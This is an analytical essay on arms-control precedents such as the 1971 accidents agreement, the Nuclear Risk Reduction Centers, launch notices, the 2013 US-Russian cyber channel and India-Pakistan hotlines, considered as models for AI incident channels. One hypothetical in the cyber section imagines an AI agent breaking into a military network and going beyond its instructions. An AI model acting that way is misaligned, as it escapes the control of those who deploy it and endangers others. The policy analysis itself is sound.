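### Its legal status and the commission that supervised it

The accidents agreement appears to still be in force between the United States and Russia, which took over the Soviet Union's treaty obligations. It has no expiry date, and neither government has publicly renounced it. The 1987 agreement on Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (United Nations copy) and the 1988 launch-notification agreement (reprinted in Russian Life, 2009) both reaffirmed it. The expiry of New START did not affect it, because it never depended on that treaty. But its legal survival does not show that the governments would use it. Notices under the agreement are normally confidential,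 so outsiders can't tell how often either side has complied.

In December 1972 Washington and Moscow created the Standing Consultative Commission, which was to meet privately at least twice a year to deal with questions about carrying out the SALT agreements. Its founding memorandum made it responsible for the ABM Treaty, the Interim Agreement and the 1971 accidents agreement. The accidents agreement had provided only for consultations "as mutually agreed", but the later treaties gave officials a standing forum to discuss it for three decades.

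The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* reports that the commission's delegations signed two common understandings during a spring session, one concerning the accidents agreement. Histories of this 1985 text say it clarified the duty to consult about nuclear incidents caused by terrorists or other unauthorised groups. The 1971 agreement had no clause about terrorism, but later negotiators could address it without reopening the whole agreement. This is the best precedent here for an understanding on AI or cyberattacks.

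The same route is harder today. The commission did not outlast the ABM Treaty, so no body responsible for the 1971 agreement now meets regularly. Article 7 still allows consultations, but one government would have to propose them and the other accept.

### The political agreement of 1973 and the European copies

Moscow still wanted a broader political understanding after the negotiators left it out of the accidents agreement. In 1972 Brezhnev proposed that the superpowers promise not to use nuclear weapons against each other. The United States refused because its plans to defend Western Europe included the possible first use of nuclear weapons. Kissinger spent about a year negotiating a weaker version, the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in Washington on 22 June 1973.

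The 1973 agreement commits the two countries to avoid situations that could dangerously worsen their relations, and to refrain from threatening or using force where that might endanger peace. If there seems to be a risk of nuclear war between them, or between either of them and another country, they must begin urgent consultations. The agreement also preserves the right of self-defence and existing obligations to allies. Unlike the accidents agreement, it doesn't specify technical events that would oblige an official to send a message.

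The 1973 agreement's first serious test came four months later, in the Middle East war. After Brezhnev suggested that Soviet forces might act alone in Egypt, the United States put its forces worldwide on higher alert. Nixon replied that unilateral Soviet action would violate the agreement, using it as an argument against the move. The two governments were communicating, but the agreement did not prevent the confrontation. Some in Moscow could reasonably have asked whether the American alert was also a violation. The episode supports doubts about the value of general principles, though it is hard to know whether either leader would have acted less cautiously without them.

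France and Britain copied the 1971 accidents agreement. The French and Soviet foreign ministers exchanged letters on accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons in July 1976, and Britain signed its own agreement with Moscow in October 1977. Both texts kept the central duties to maintain safeguards and report dangerous accidents, and both relied on the direct lines to Moscow that the two countries had set up in the 1960s. This is clear evidence of spillover by copying. France had not taken part in SALT, and neither country had to settle the size of its arsenal first. As with the hotlines, though, copying spread a risk-reduction measure to new pairs of countries but did not lead to limits on weapons.

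### Rules for encounters at sea

The Incidents at Sea Agreement dates from the same period. In the 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft often followed each other at close range, and crews sometimes made mock attacks. The destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in May 1967. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. Naval officers negotiated the agreement, which the two governments signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972, one day before the SALT agreements.

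The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement requires US and Soviet ships to follow the international collision rules and stay far enough apart to avoid risk, but it sets no minimum distance. Crews must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Pilots must take great care when approaching the other side's ships and aircraft. The navies exchange information about incidents through their attachés and meet every year to review how the rules are working.

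The naval talks had their own origin and negotiators, so SALT did not produce this agreement. The signing of both agreements at the same summit is better evidence of a common cause, since both leaders wanted agreements to sign in Moscow. The naval agreement proved useful for longer than the Interim Agreement, which was meant to last only five years. At its annual meetings, officers who knew the technical problems could discuss them, usually away from publicity. Britain and several other countries later signed similar agreements with Moscow. However, the agreement covered the high seas, and it did not clearly apply in February 1988, when Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed as territorial.

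In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would set expectations for how uncrewed ships, aircraft and other military systems behave when they can act without direct human control. Such rules are attractive because they cover behaviour that the other side can observe. A navy can see whether a drone has come too close or made a mock attack without inspecting its software, which no government would willingly open to a rival.

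The comparison is weaker when something goes wrong. Under the 1972 agreement, an officer can ask the captain what happened and take the answer to the annual meeting. The operators of an autonomous vessel may not know why it turned towards another ship, and if they deny ordering the turn, they may be telling the truth but find it hard to prove. In the first few minutes, a common set of signals for uncrewed craft and a named officer who can order each one to withdraw would probably help more than an explanation of the software.

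## The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers and the missile treaties

The 1971 accidents agreement and the 1972 naval agreement both required notice of some missile launches, but neither created an office to handle the messages. In 1982 three American senators, Sam Nunn, John Warner and Henry Jackson, began to press for more. Their amendment to a defence bill required the Pentagon to study several ways to reduce nuclear risk, including a US-Soviet "crisis control center".

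### From crisis control to message handling

In its April 1983 answer, the Pentagon favoured better communication links, such as fax machines for the hotline, but called a joint centre premature. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1984), defence officials feared that the centre would help Soviet espionage and disinformation and slow decisions when speed mattered most. They also worried that a standing centre would entitle Moscow to discuss any crisis, including ones that Soviet involvement would make worse.

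Nunn and Warner had meanwhile set up a working group of former officials. It reported in November 1983, after an alarming autumn in which Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet satellites produced the false alarm of September, and Moscow misread a NATO nuclear exercise, Able Archer. As with the hotline, the idea was older than the scare, but the scare won it support. The group wanted round-the-clock centres in both capitals, with joint staffing as a later step. A Senate resolution of 1984 suggested five functions for them:

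- agreeing on procedures for nuclear incidents caused by third parties
- staying in contact during such an incident
- sharing information about attempts by terrorists or similar groups to get nuclear weapons or materials
- explaining military activities that might look threatening in a crisis
- discussing nuclear doctrine and forces.

Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed at their Geneva summit in November 1985 to have experts study the idea. Formal negotiations took only three days, in January and May 1987, and the foreign ministers signed the agreement in Washington on 15 September. The agreement left out almost everything on the Senate's list. The centres would pass on messages that other agreements required and any others a government chose to send.

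According to CIA reports cited by Gottemoeller and Zhukov, American delegates proposed wider roles for the centres, including notices of military exercises, but the Soviet side insisted on limiting them to nuclear matters. The reports suggest that some American commentators were wrong to suspect the Reagan administration of shrinking the plan to keep Congress out of the negotiations. Supporters of the centres had not expected them to settle crises. Blechman and Krepon (1986), two members of the working group, advised starting with exchanges of data and thought it unwise to use the centres to resolve disputes. The narrow version also met most of the Pentagon's objections, since each government would run its own office and no Soviet officer would sit in the American one.

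### Two offices and a fax link

The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence. Both began work on 1 April 1988. In Washington, diplomats, civil servants and technicians keep watch in shifts. According to the State Department's text and history of the 1987 agreement, the centres are separate from the hotline, which only heads of government use, and are not meant to manage crises. The messages they are required to send, called notifications, follow an agreed format. Either government may also send other messages as a gesture of good will. Representatives of the two centres meet at least once a year to discuss how the system is working.

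The centers copied most of their equipment from the hotline. A protocol to the agreement required the same type of machines and the same maintenance procedures. Faxes travelled over two satellite circuits, one American-backed and one Soviet, at 4,800 bits per second. Encryption worked much as it had on the 1963 hotline, but with the random key on floppy disks instead of paper tape. The Soviet Union paid for the equipment the Americans supplied.

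The centres clearly reused work done for the hotline, whose technicians had already solved the engineering problems. This helps to explain how the centres could open less than seven months after the signing. The main obstacle had been the Pentagon's objection to what a centre might do, which the negotiators overcame by giving the centres a very limited role.

The first list of notifications under the 1987 agreement contained only the missile launches that the 1971 and 1972 agreements already covered. Article 2 lets the two governments change the list by mutual consent as they conclude new agreements, so they could use later treaties to give the centres more work without renegotiating the 1987 agreement.

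### How a launch notice travels

The naval agreement required warnings to ships and aircraft, but the warnings did not have to identify the hazard as a missile. Neither of the earlier agreements covered a missile test within a country's own territory.

In 1982 Reagan proposed advance notice of every launch of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) or submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM). According to the State Department's history of the launch-notification agreement, negotiators in the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) wrote procedures for this into their joint draft treaty. In May 1988, while that treaty was still unfinished, the United States suggested signing the notification part separately. According to a White House fact sheet held by the Reagan Library (1988), the Soviets accepted the idea on a Sunday and produced a draft very similar to the American one. The foreign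 ministers signed the agreement in Moscow two days later, on 31 May.

This repeats the pattern of 1971, when delegations that could not agree on missile limits settled a smaller matter first. It is also a fairly strong case of spillover, because the START talks had supplied both an agreed procedure and an occasion to sign. Two days would hardly have been enough without those talks.

For a Russian missile test, the procedure works as follows:

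1. The Russian military chooses a date, a launch area and an impact area.
2. At least 24 hours in advance, the Moscow centre sends these details to Washington. For a submarine launch, it may name only a sea or a quarter of an ocean, which keeps the submarine's position secret. It gives coordinates for the impact area, but Russia decides how large an area to declare.
3. A communications officer in Washington receives the notice and hands it to a watch officer, who translates it and drafts a cable. The centre's front office reviews the cable.
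4. The watch officer sends the cable to the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's command post, and to interested offices in the State Department.
5. The notice remains valid for four days, counting from the planned launch date. Russia does not have to report a postponement within that period or a cancellation.

Watch officer Jonathan Winward described the American steps in a transcript that the State Department released on the same day as Gottemoeller (2012), *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC) Ribbon Cutting Ceremony*.

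The notice does not have to give the hour of the launch, the type of missile or the purpose of the test, and the test does not need Washington's approval. If American satellites then detect a launch, officers can compare its origin and course with what Moscow declared. This makes the notice considerably more useful than a leader's assurance of peaceful intentions, which officers would have to take on trust. However, the agreement does not cover shorter-range missiles, and it binds only two countries.

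### More treaties, more messages

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 brought the centres their first heavy message traffic. It eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan, Soviet Aide OK Modest Nuclear Accord* reported that when the agreement creating the centres was signed three months earlier, Reagan and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, both hoped it would lead to larger treaties. The INF Treaty did follow, but its negotiations were already under way during the talks on the centres, and neither centre was open when Reagan and Gorbachev signed it. Both agreements more likely resulted from improving relations between the two leaders.

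The centres helped the two sides carry out the INF Treaty. Each side had to supply data on its missiles and give notice of inspections and of the missiles' movement and destruction. According to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012), the American and Soviet centres had exchanged 1,800 messages by the end of 1988, almost all of them under the treaty. The first Soviet notification arrived on 2 June, the day after the treaty entered into force.

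Other agreements added to the work:

| Agreement | Signed | Main messages through the centres |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | 1987 | Missile data, eliminations and inspections |
| Launch-notification agreement | 1988 | Every ICBM and SLBM launch, at least 24 hours ahead |
| Strategic-exercises agreement | 1989 | One major exercise involving heavy bombers each year, at least 14 days ahead |
| Vienna Document and Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty | 1990 | Troops, equipment and military activities in Europe |
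| START | 1991 | Data on long-range forces, inspections and more detailed launch notices |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | Declarations and inspections |
| New START | 2010 | Movements of missiles, bomber flights, production, eliminations and inspections |

The exercises agreement, summarised in NonPro Archive's *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990), extended advance notice from launches to large bomber exercises. These exercises can resemble preparations for an attack, and two weeks' warning gives the other side time to ask questions.

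START made launch notices a tool of verification. Besides the place and date, the testing state had to declare which radio frequencies the missile would use to send telemetry (data on its performance during flight) and whether the test would use encryption. These details helped the other side record and interpret the signals, and so judge what the missile could do.

New START notices tracked individual missiles from the factory to a base and from a base to maintenance. Inspectors could then visit a site and compare what they found with the declared data. Without these inspections, the notices would have been unsupported statements, and inspectors needed the notices to know what they should find.

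Having the centres already in place also made some smaller steps easier. In 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed that the centres would exchange quarterly figures on long-range weapons and plans to deactivate them, which they did for fifteen years. After the Soviet Union broke up, the American centre set up links with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine to carry out the missile treaties there. From 2013, the United States and Russia used their link for messages about cyber incidents as well.

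By 2012 the American centre was handling about 7,000 notifications a year with more than fifty countries and international bodies, according to Gottemoeller. Figures from the centre's director, which Gottemoeller and Zhukov published, show how much of the later Russian traffic came from one treaty:

| Year | New START notices from Russia | New START notices to Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,035 | 1,172 |
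| 2018 | 941 | 1,479 |
| 2019 | 854 | 1,514 |
| 2020 | 825 | 1,295 |
| 2021 | 677 | 1,027 |
| 2022 | 891 | 1,182 |

In 2022 these notices made up about two-fifths of everything the American centre exchanged with its partners. Russia sent more of them that year, when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, than in 2021.

Negotiators of START and New START therefore already had a secure link and trained staff. This helped but was hardly decisive, and New START still required new software and a better translation tool.

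### The data centre that never opened

A launch notice helps only if it reaches the officers who watch for missiles. In January 1995, Norwegian scientists launched a large research rocket after informing the Russian foreign ministry. The message never reached the warning crews, who briefly took the rocket for an American missile. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases they would use to order a nuclear strike.

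Russia's warning satellites were also deteriorating, which made false alarms more dangerous for the United States as well. In September 1998 Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share data from their early-warning systems. The two governments would report what their satellites and radars had detected, including launches by other countries, whereas in a launch notice a government reports what it plans to do.

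Steinbruner recounts in *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* that the talks stopped in spring 1999, when Russia objected to NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. Fear of computer failures at the turn of the millennium then led to a trial. Eighteen Russian officers worked with Americans at a temporary centre in Colorado from 21 December 1999 to 16 January 2000, apparently on very good terms.

On 4 June 2000, Clinton and Vladimir Putin, Yeltsin's successor, signed an agreement to set up a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000), officers from both countries would work joint shifts under two heads with equal authority. They would report each launch in close to real time if possible, giving its time, place and direction, the class of missile, and where and when it would probably land. Drawing on the 1971 accidents agreement,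 the memorandum also invited voluntary reports on other objects and experiments that might confuse warning systems. In December the two governments signed a companion agreement on advance notice of missile and space launches, which Bleek reported would take effect when the centre opened.

The centre was supposed to start work within a year, but the memorandum had left taxes to be settled later and prohibited construction until the two sides agreed on liability for damage. Russia wanted the United States to pay tax on imported equipment and accept liability for the construction. American officials did not want to set a precedent for other projects in Russia. Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official, told a seminar in 2001 that these issues were holding up the project, according to Fox News. The new Bush administration was also reviewing its policy towards Moscow and had less interest in the plan.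 By mid-2001 the building intended for the centre stood abandoned.

Liability and taxes, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation blames for the failure, are only part of the explanation. In 2006 the two governments settled the same issues for another project, and American officials hoped to use that settlement as a precedent. The following spring, Russian officials told Arms Control Today that the centre's fate now depended on an American plan to put ten missile interceptors in Poland (*U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle*). They did not want to reveal sensitive details of their warning system to a country that was building missile defences near Russia. This linkage to missile defence hurt the centre's prospects just as the legal problem looked solvable.

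Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev revived the plan in 2009. Collina (2010) reported in *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification* that the centre had still not been set up a year later. The memorandum's ten-year term was due to end in June 2010 unless the governments extended it.

The centre might not have helped much in a confrontation. Steinbruner notes that each side would have shared processed results but not raw sensor data. Reports would have distinguished a single launch from several, but would not have included the exact number or the uncertainty of the readings. Geoffrey Forden, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that Russian officers would not rely on American data when relations were tense, and that Washington should help Russia repair its own system instead. His objection is persuasive, because Russia would have needed American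 data most where its own sensors had no coverage and it could not check what it was told.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers avoided these problems because each government worked on its own soil with its own staff, and reported its own plans and weapons. The Moscow centre required foreign staff, imported equipment and information about what each side's sensors could see. Sharing information about how well AI performs in warning systems would raise similar fears of exposing a weakness. Al-Sayed (2026) points out in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks with a Bilateral Communication Channel?* that private companies hold much of the relevant information about AI, which also makes the 1987 centres harder to copy.

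### Routine messages and real crises

Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, and Zhukov argue that exchanging routine messages creates a habit of communication that could be vital in a crisis. Staff at the centres test the line every two hours. Because the two governments have agreed the formats in advance, a duty officer can send a notice without a minister having to call. The officer who receives the notice knows that it is authentic and who needs to see it.

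After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, American forces moved to a higher alert level, DEFCON 3, while the Pentagon's military link to Moscow was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center to tell the Russians about the alert and assure them that it was "not directed at Russia". No treaty required this message, but the line and the staff to send it were already in place.

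Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with the 1995 Norwegian rocket launch, and think the Russian centre would have got Norway's notice to the right people. That is plausible, since the centre belongs to the defence ministry. But the notice was lost inside the Russian government, and a better channel from abroad does not guarantee that a ministry will pass a warning on. The 2001 case was also an easy test. Relations were fairly good, Putin telephoned President George W. Bush to offer help, and the two governments had nothing to settle.

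Critics can fairly object that watch officers have no authority to bargain, make promises or explain a leader's intentions. Gottemoeller and Zhukov accept that the centres could not deal with Russia's deliberate nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine, that message counts do not measure risk, and that little public evidence connects the centres with the absence of accidental escalation. The objection is serious for the crisis centres that Nunn and Warner first imagined, but much weaker for the offices that the governments built, which can still deliver a plain fact quickly when neither side wants a misunderstanding.

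The habit of communication seems to keep staff and equipment ready. There is much less reason to think that political leaders pick up the habit or become more willing to sign the next treaty. Nearly 35 years of regular messages did not stop Russia from suspending New START in February 2023. The volume of messages had always depended on the treaties, so it fell when most New START notifications ended. The centres stayed open, and launch notices continued.

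## The 2013 US–Russian agreement to report cyber incidents over the nuclear link

In June 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to send messages about cyber incidents over the link between their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. This is the closest precedent for reporting AI incidents through nuclear channels. The agreement extended a system built for missiles to cover attacks on computers, which satellites cannot detect.

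### Three links

Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced the agreement on 17 June at a summit in Northern Ireland. Their *Joint Statement by President Barack Obama and President Vladimir V. Putin* (2013) lists three means of communication and creates a working group to develop further measures. The White House's fact sheet on the agreement, *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*, explains who would use each means of communication.

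| Link | Who communicates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Computer emergency teams | The US team, in the Department of Homeland Security, and its Russian counterpart | Regular exchange of technical data on malicious software that seems to come from the other country |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | The State Department and the Russian Ministry of Defence | Formal questions about incidents serious enough to worry a government |
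| Voice line | The White House cybersecurity coordinator and the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council | Direct talks in a crisis that a cyber incident has caused |

The emergency teams were to exchange information such as the internet addresses of computers known to host malicious activity, with personal details removed. The centres would also carry advance warnings of cyber exercises that the other side might mistake for an attack. These warnings are the nearest equivalent to launch notices. A Washington Post report, reposted by the Spanish-language blog El Derecho del Ciberespacio (2013), describes both the data exchange and the warnings.

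The talks had begun in Moscow in February 2011. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Discuss Cyber Hotline* records that Washington proposed the first two links, and Moscow asked for the voice line. Washington also proposed that the two militaries exchange papers on their cyber strategies. The negotiators hoped to finish work on the American proposals by the end of 2011, but had completed only the exchange of papers by then.

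### What the old link supplied and what it lacked

The White House said the nuclear centres already had staff and a secure line, so a government could use them to make a formal inquiry quickly. The voice line also became part of the existing hotline system. Neither government had to construct a building or admit foreign officers, requirements that had helped to stop the joint data centre in Moscow.

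Reusing the nuclear link saved equipment and staff, but it does not seem to have reduced the bargaining much. The cyber talks took more than two years, whereas the formal negotiations on the centres had taken three days. The existing link helped little with the new questions that cyber incidents raised.

The governments had to decide what a message should contain. Unlike a launch notice, a question about a cyber incident has to describe something the sender may only partly understand. They agreed on a template for these messages but do not appear to have published it.

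Watch officers can't judge whether code is hostile, so the centres passed inquiries to what the White House called "competent authorities". On the Russian side, one of these was a cyber centre within the Federal Security Service (FSB), an intelligence agency that conducts its own hacking operations. The office best able to answer a question about an attack may therefore belong to the agency suspected of carrying it out.

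The hardest question was what counted as an incident. An American official told Nakashima (2012), a Washington Post reporter, that the channel was for activity "of such substantial concern that it could be perceived as threatening national security", not for everyday use. Each government would still have to decide for itself whether an intrusion was that serious.

The two governments disagreed about what cybersecurity meant. According to former officials cited in The Daily Beast's *This Hotline Could Keep the U.S. and Russia From Cyberwar*, Americans took it to mean protecting computer systems from intrusion, while the Russians used a much broader definition that included monitoring private communications. Moscow was also seeking a UN treaty endorsing a role for governments in controlling online speech. The negotiators left that dispute out, along with criminal hacking and economic espionage,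 much as their predecessors had left underground tests out of the 1963 test-ban treaty. This made agreement possible, but the two governments had never settled whether stealing and publishing a political party's emails was a cybersecurity incident, a matter of information control or ordinary spying.

### The warning of October 2016

That gap mattered in 2016, when Russian intelligence officers stole emails from the Democratic Party and passed them on for publication. Obama warned Putin in person in September. On 7 October, the day the US government publicly accused Russia, Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice, gave the Russian ambassador a written warning for Putin.

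On 31 October, eight days before the presidential election, Washington sent another warning over the link between the nuclear centres. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* describes this as the first use of the cyber channel. White House staff had spent weeks discussing when and how to send the message, which referred to the accusation of 7 October and to the scanning of state election systems. According to NBC Philadelphia, Washington also told Moscow in the message that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applied in cyberspace and that it would hold Russia to that law.

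Accounts of Moscow's reply differ. Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, told The Daily Beast that Moscow took a couple of days to ask for more information, and that the exchange ended there. The Senate Intelligence Committee, working from State Department records, counted eight messages, four from each side, only three of them substantive. The Americans sent further technical data. Moscow denied any connection with the activity and said it had also been a victim of some of it. The Committee's count is more reliable than Daniel's memory, but censors removed part of the first message from the published report.

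The Russians described their part more favourably. In December 2018, Nikolai Murashov, deputy head of the FSB's cyber centre, said his agency had given specific answers and would publish the correspondence if Washington agreed, according to Fox Business' *Russian official offers to unveil correspondence with US*.

American officials disagreed about the merits of the message. Rice told the Committee that using the channel was not an escalation. It answered a frequent Russian complaint that Washington did not raise such matters through official channels. But a senior intelligence official told NBC that the message was "muddled" because it drew no clear line and did not state the consequences of crossing it.

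*Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016), an article on the blog Electrospaces, makes the different criticism that the channel was for technical facts about intrusions that might look like a deliberate attack, whereas this message was a political warning. The article suggests that the White House wanted to send a written message but thought the leaders' hotline was too dramatic. It also objects to officials leaking the contents, since governments are less likely to be frank if they expect to read their words in the press.

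The criticism about purpose is persuasive. Washington asked Moscow to explain what had happened but also made a threat that presumed its guilt, which made a denial the easiest reply. Still, the link delivered a written text and technical evidence, as it was supposed to, while the two governments were at odds over Ukraine and Syria.

There is little reason to think the channel changed Russian behaviour. Senior Obama administration officials believed their warnings had worked, but the Senate Intelligence Committee found that Russia kept releasing stolen emails, running covert social media accounts and penetrating state voting systems through election day. It concluded that the warnings "may or may not" have moderated Moscow's activity. Even if they did, the message sent over the channel on 31 October was the last of several, and American officials thought they had already delivered the main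 warning when Obama met Putin in September.

### Problems that would carry over to AI

A missile's path shows where it came from, but a cyberattacker can work through computers in other countries, and the victim may not know at first whether a failure is an attack at all. Investigators can need far more time to find out than a missile warning would allow. In 2016, the press first reported Russian hackers in the Democratic Party's network in June, and the US government did not publicly accuse Russia until October, almost four months later.

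Even a well-supported accusation may not persuade the other government. In Newsweek's *Interview by Acting Director of the Department of International Information Security* (2022), the Russian diplomat Artur Lyukmanov dismissed American findings as "political attribution" and called for the two countries' agencies to investigate incidents directly. This would mean sharing evidence with the suspected government, but without an agreed standard of proof, each side repeats its position.

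AI would make responsibility harder to establish. If an AI agent breaks into a military network, the victim may trace the software to a country or a company without learning whether an officer ordered the intrusion, a criminal rented the model or the agent went beyond its instructions. A message limited to observable facts, such as which system the intruder entered and when, would be easier to agree on than one that has to name a culprit.

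The second difficulty is secrecy. Like a report under the 1971 accidents agreement, a report of a cyber incident might expose a weakness, and showing the evidence may also reveal how the government spies. In 2016 Rice's group of senior officials shared the most sensitive intelligence so narrowly that Daniel, the American official on the voice line, did not see it until after the election. A technical expert on an AI channel could similarly be able to discuss the software without knowing what the president knows. If a warning system's AI had misread certain sensor data, its owner would have an even stronger reason to stay silent, because a rival who learned the details could try to cause the same error.

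The third problem is that the incident may be deliberate. The negotiators of 2013 wanted to prevent a conflict that neither side intended, but in 2016 there was no misunderstanding for Moscow to clear up. Luke Dembosky, a former Justice Department official who had worked in Moscow, told The Daily Beast that hotlines would fail without some trust between the countries. This is slightly overstated, since even governments that distrust each other can want to explain a real accident. But an attacker could use an AI channel to claim that the software had malfunctioned, and the recipient would have few ways to check.

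Advance notices avoid much of this. A government that plans a cyber exercise, or a trial of armed drones that choose their own routes, knows who is responsible and can decide how much to disclose. The other side can compare what it sees with the notice, as it does with missile tests. Notices cover only activities that a government is willing to announce, but they are probably the part of the 2013 agreement that would transfer most easily to AI.

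### After Crimea and the invasion of Ukraine

The working group first met in Washington in November 2013. A few months later Russia seized Crimea, and the United States suspended the presidential commission to which the group belonged. The two governments thus lost the forum in which they could have improved the template or agreed on a definition. The links stayed in use, however. The nuclear centres carried the messages of 2016, and a former White House official told The Daily Beast that staff had tested the voice line with Moscow every day.

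*Mutual Warning*, by the Russian researcher Shakirov, describes the cyber talks as frozen throughout Donald Trump's first term, when Russian election interference made them politically toxic in Washington. In 2020, Putin proposed restoring a regular dialogue and keeping the channels through the nuclear centres and the emergency teams running continuously (*Statement by H.E. Mr. Vladimir Putin, President of the Russian Federation*).

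President Joe Biden and Putin restarted talks at their Geneva summit in June 2021. Biden's main concern was ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A criminal group had recently used it to shut down a fuel pipeline on the American east coast. The Russians wanted a broader agenda, and their deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, called for discussions on preventing interference with military command and control systems. The Americans concentrated on crime, and in January 2022 Russian police arrested 14 members of the hacking group REvil, including one whom the White House blamed for the pipeline attack.

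This was the most concrete result of a decade of cyber diplomacy between the two countries, and it came from police work on a matter the 2013 agreement did not cover. But after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the White House left the working group and closed the communication channel the governments had opened after Geneva. In December 2025 the Russian head of the group, Oleg Khramov, said that cooperation had not resumed, according to TASS's *US not cooperating with Russia's Security Council on cybersecurity since 2022*.

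Shakirov makes clear that the channel Washington shut down was the one from 2021, although Russian officials often call it "the" cyber channel, as if it were the only one. The nuclear centres remained open, and neither government has publicly withdrawn its permission to use them for cyber incidents. It is not known whether anyone has used them for this purpose since 2022. Shakirov considers the 2013 measures poorly suited to the war in Ukraine, in which volunteers and criminal groups attack each side's networks and neither government does much to restrain its own sympathisers.

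### Contact points at the OSCE and the United Nations

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which has 57 member states including the United States and Russia, adopted cyber measures in December 2013 and added to them in 2016. Members may share their cyber strategies, consult about incidents and name officials for others to contact. The United States and Russia had promised to promote such measures in the OSCE in the *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission*, which the White House issued in November 2013. Their own agreement may have made the OSCE measures easier to adopt, but OSCE members had been negotiating since 2012, so the two sets of measures developed largely in parallel.

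Having contact points did not keep disputes private. In June 2022, Buyakevich complained about cyberattacks on Russia at a meeting of the OSCE's Permanent Council (*On massive cyberattacks against Russia*, 2022). A speech is more useful than a confidential inquiry to a government that wants other members' support.

The United Nations has a wider directory. UNIDIR's *Confidence-Building Measures* (2026) recounts that UN expert groups recommended one in 2013 and 2015. Member states launched it in May 2024. Digital Watch, which follows internet policy, reported that 116 countries had joined, with nearly 300 contacts between them. In December 2024 UN staff sent all of them a test message. Such tests matter because contact details go out of date when officials change jobs. UNIDIR (2023) found that few of the secretariats running similar directories ran them.

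Governments can use a directory to find whom to call, including in countries that have no nuclear weapons and no line to Washington or Moscow. It is cheap and easy to join. But it lacks the dedicated link and trained watch officers of the nuclear centres, and each country decides what to report. Russia has continued to support the directory while its talks with Washington are suspended. When a permanent UN forum on cybersecurity began work in July 2026, the Russian delegation called for improvements to the directory and for legally binding agreements, according to *Substantive Work of the UN Global Mechanism Has Commenced* (2026), a report by the Russian information-security association NAIIS.

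## India and Pakistan: hotlines, missile-test notices and the limits of both

The US-Soviet notices and centres developed alongside treaties on missile numbers. India and Pakistan have no treaty limiting their arsenals, and they have fought each other since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Even so, they have agreed on hotlines, notices of missile tests and a duty to report nuclear accidents, partly by adapting US-Soviet texts.

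### The operations hotline and the facility lists

The oldest link still in regular use connects the two directors general of military operations (DGMOs), the senior officers who plan and run army operations. The two armies set it up after their 1971 war. The DGMOs' offices speak every Tuesday at 10 a.m., according to Open Magazine's *The All-Weather Hotline*, and the line is open around the clock. Anil Bhatt, a former Indian DGMO, told the magazine that the system was "not defined in books, but effective in practice".

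The Tuesday calls continued during the Kargil war of 1999, after Pakistani troops had crossed the Line of Control, the military boundary in disputed Kashmir. V. P. Malik, then India's army chief, later wrote that the calls gave him an insight into Pakistani thinking. But the hotline has mostly served to carry out decisions that politicians had already made. The 1999 calls became more useful once Pakistan's leaders had decided to withdraw, because the two armies had to coordinate the details. In 2013, the prime ministers agreed in New York that the DGMOs should meet, and the officers worked out how to restore a ceasefire along the line.

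The two armies have also used their hotline to handle accidents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Resilient Nuclear Crisis Communications* (2024) describes how they used it to resolve one in October 2011, when an Indian army helicopter strayed into Pakistani-controlled territory. Pakistan returned the helicopter and its crew the same day.

The first nuclear agreement between the two countries grew out of Pakistan's fear in the 1980s that India might bomb its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, as Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. On 31 December 1988 the two governments agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations or help anyone else attack them. The agreement took effect in January 1991. It requires each country to give the other a list of its installations every 1 January, and both have done so since 1992, according to the *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear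 Installations and Facilities* (Pakistan Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

Indian and Pakistani diplomats most recently exchanged lists of nuclear installations on 1 January 2026, simultaneously in New Delhi and Islamabad. News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) reports that this was the 35th consecutive exchange. The lists are confidential, and neither country can inspect the other's sites to check whether its list is complete.

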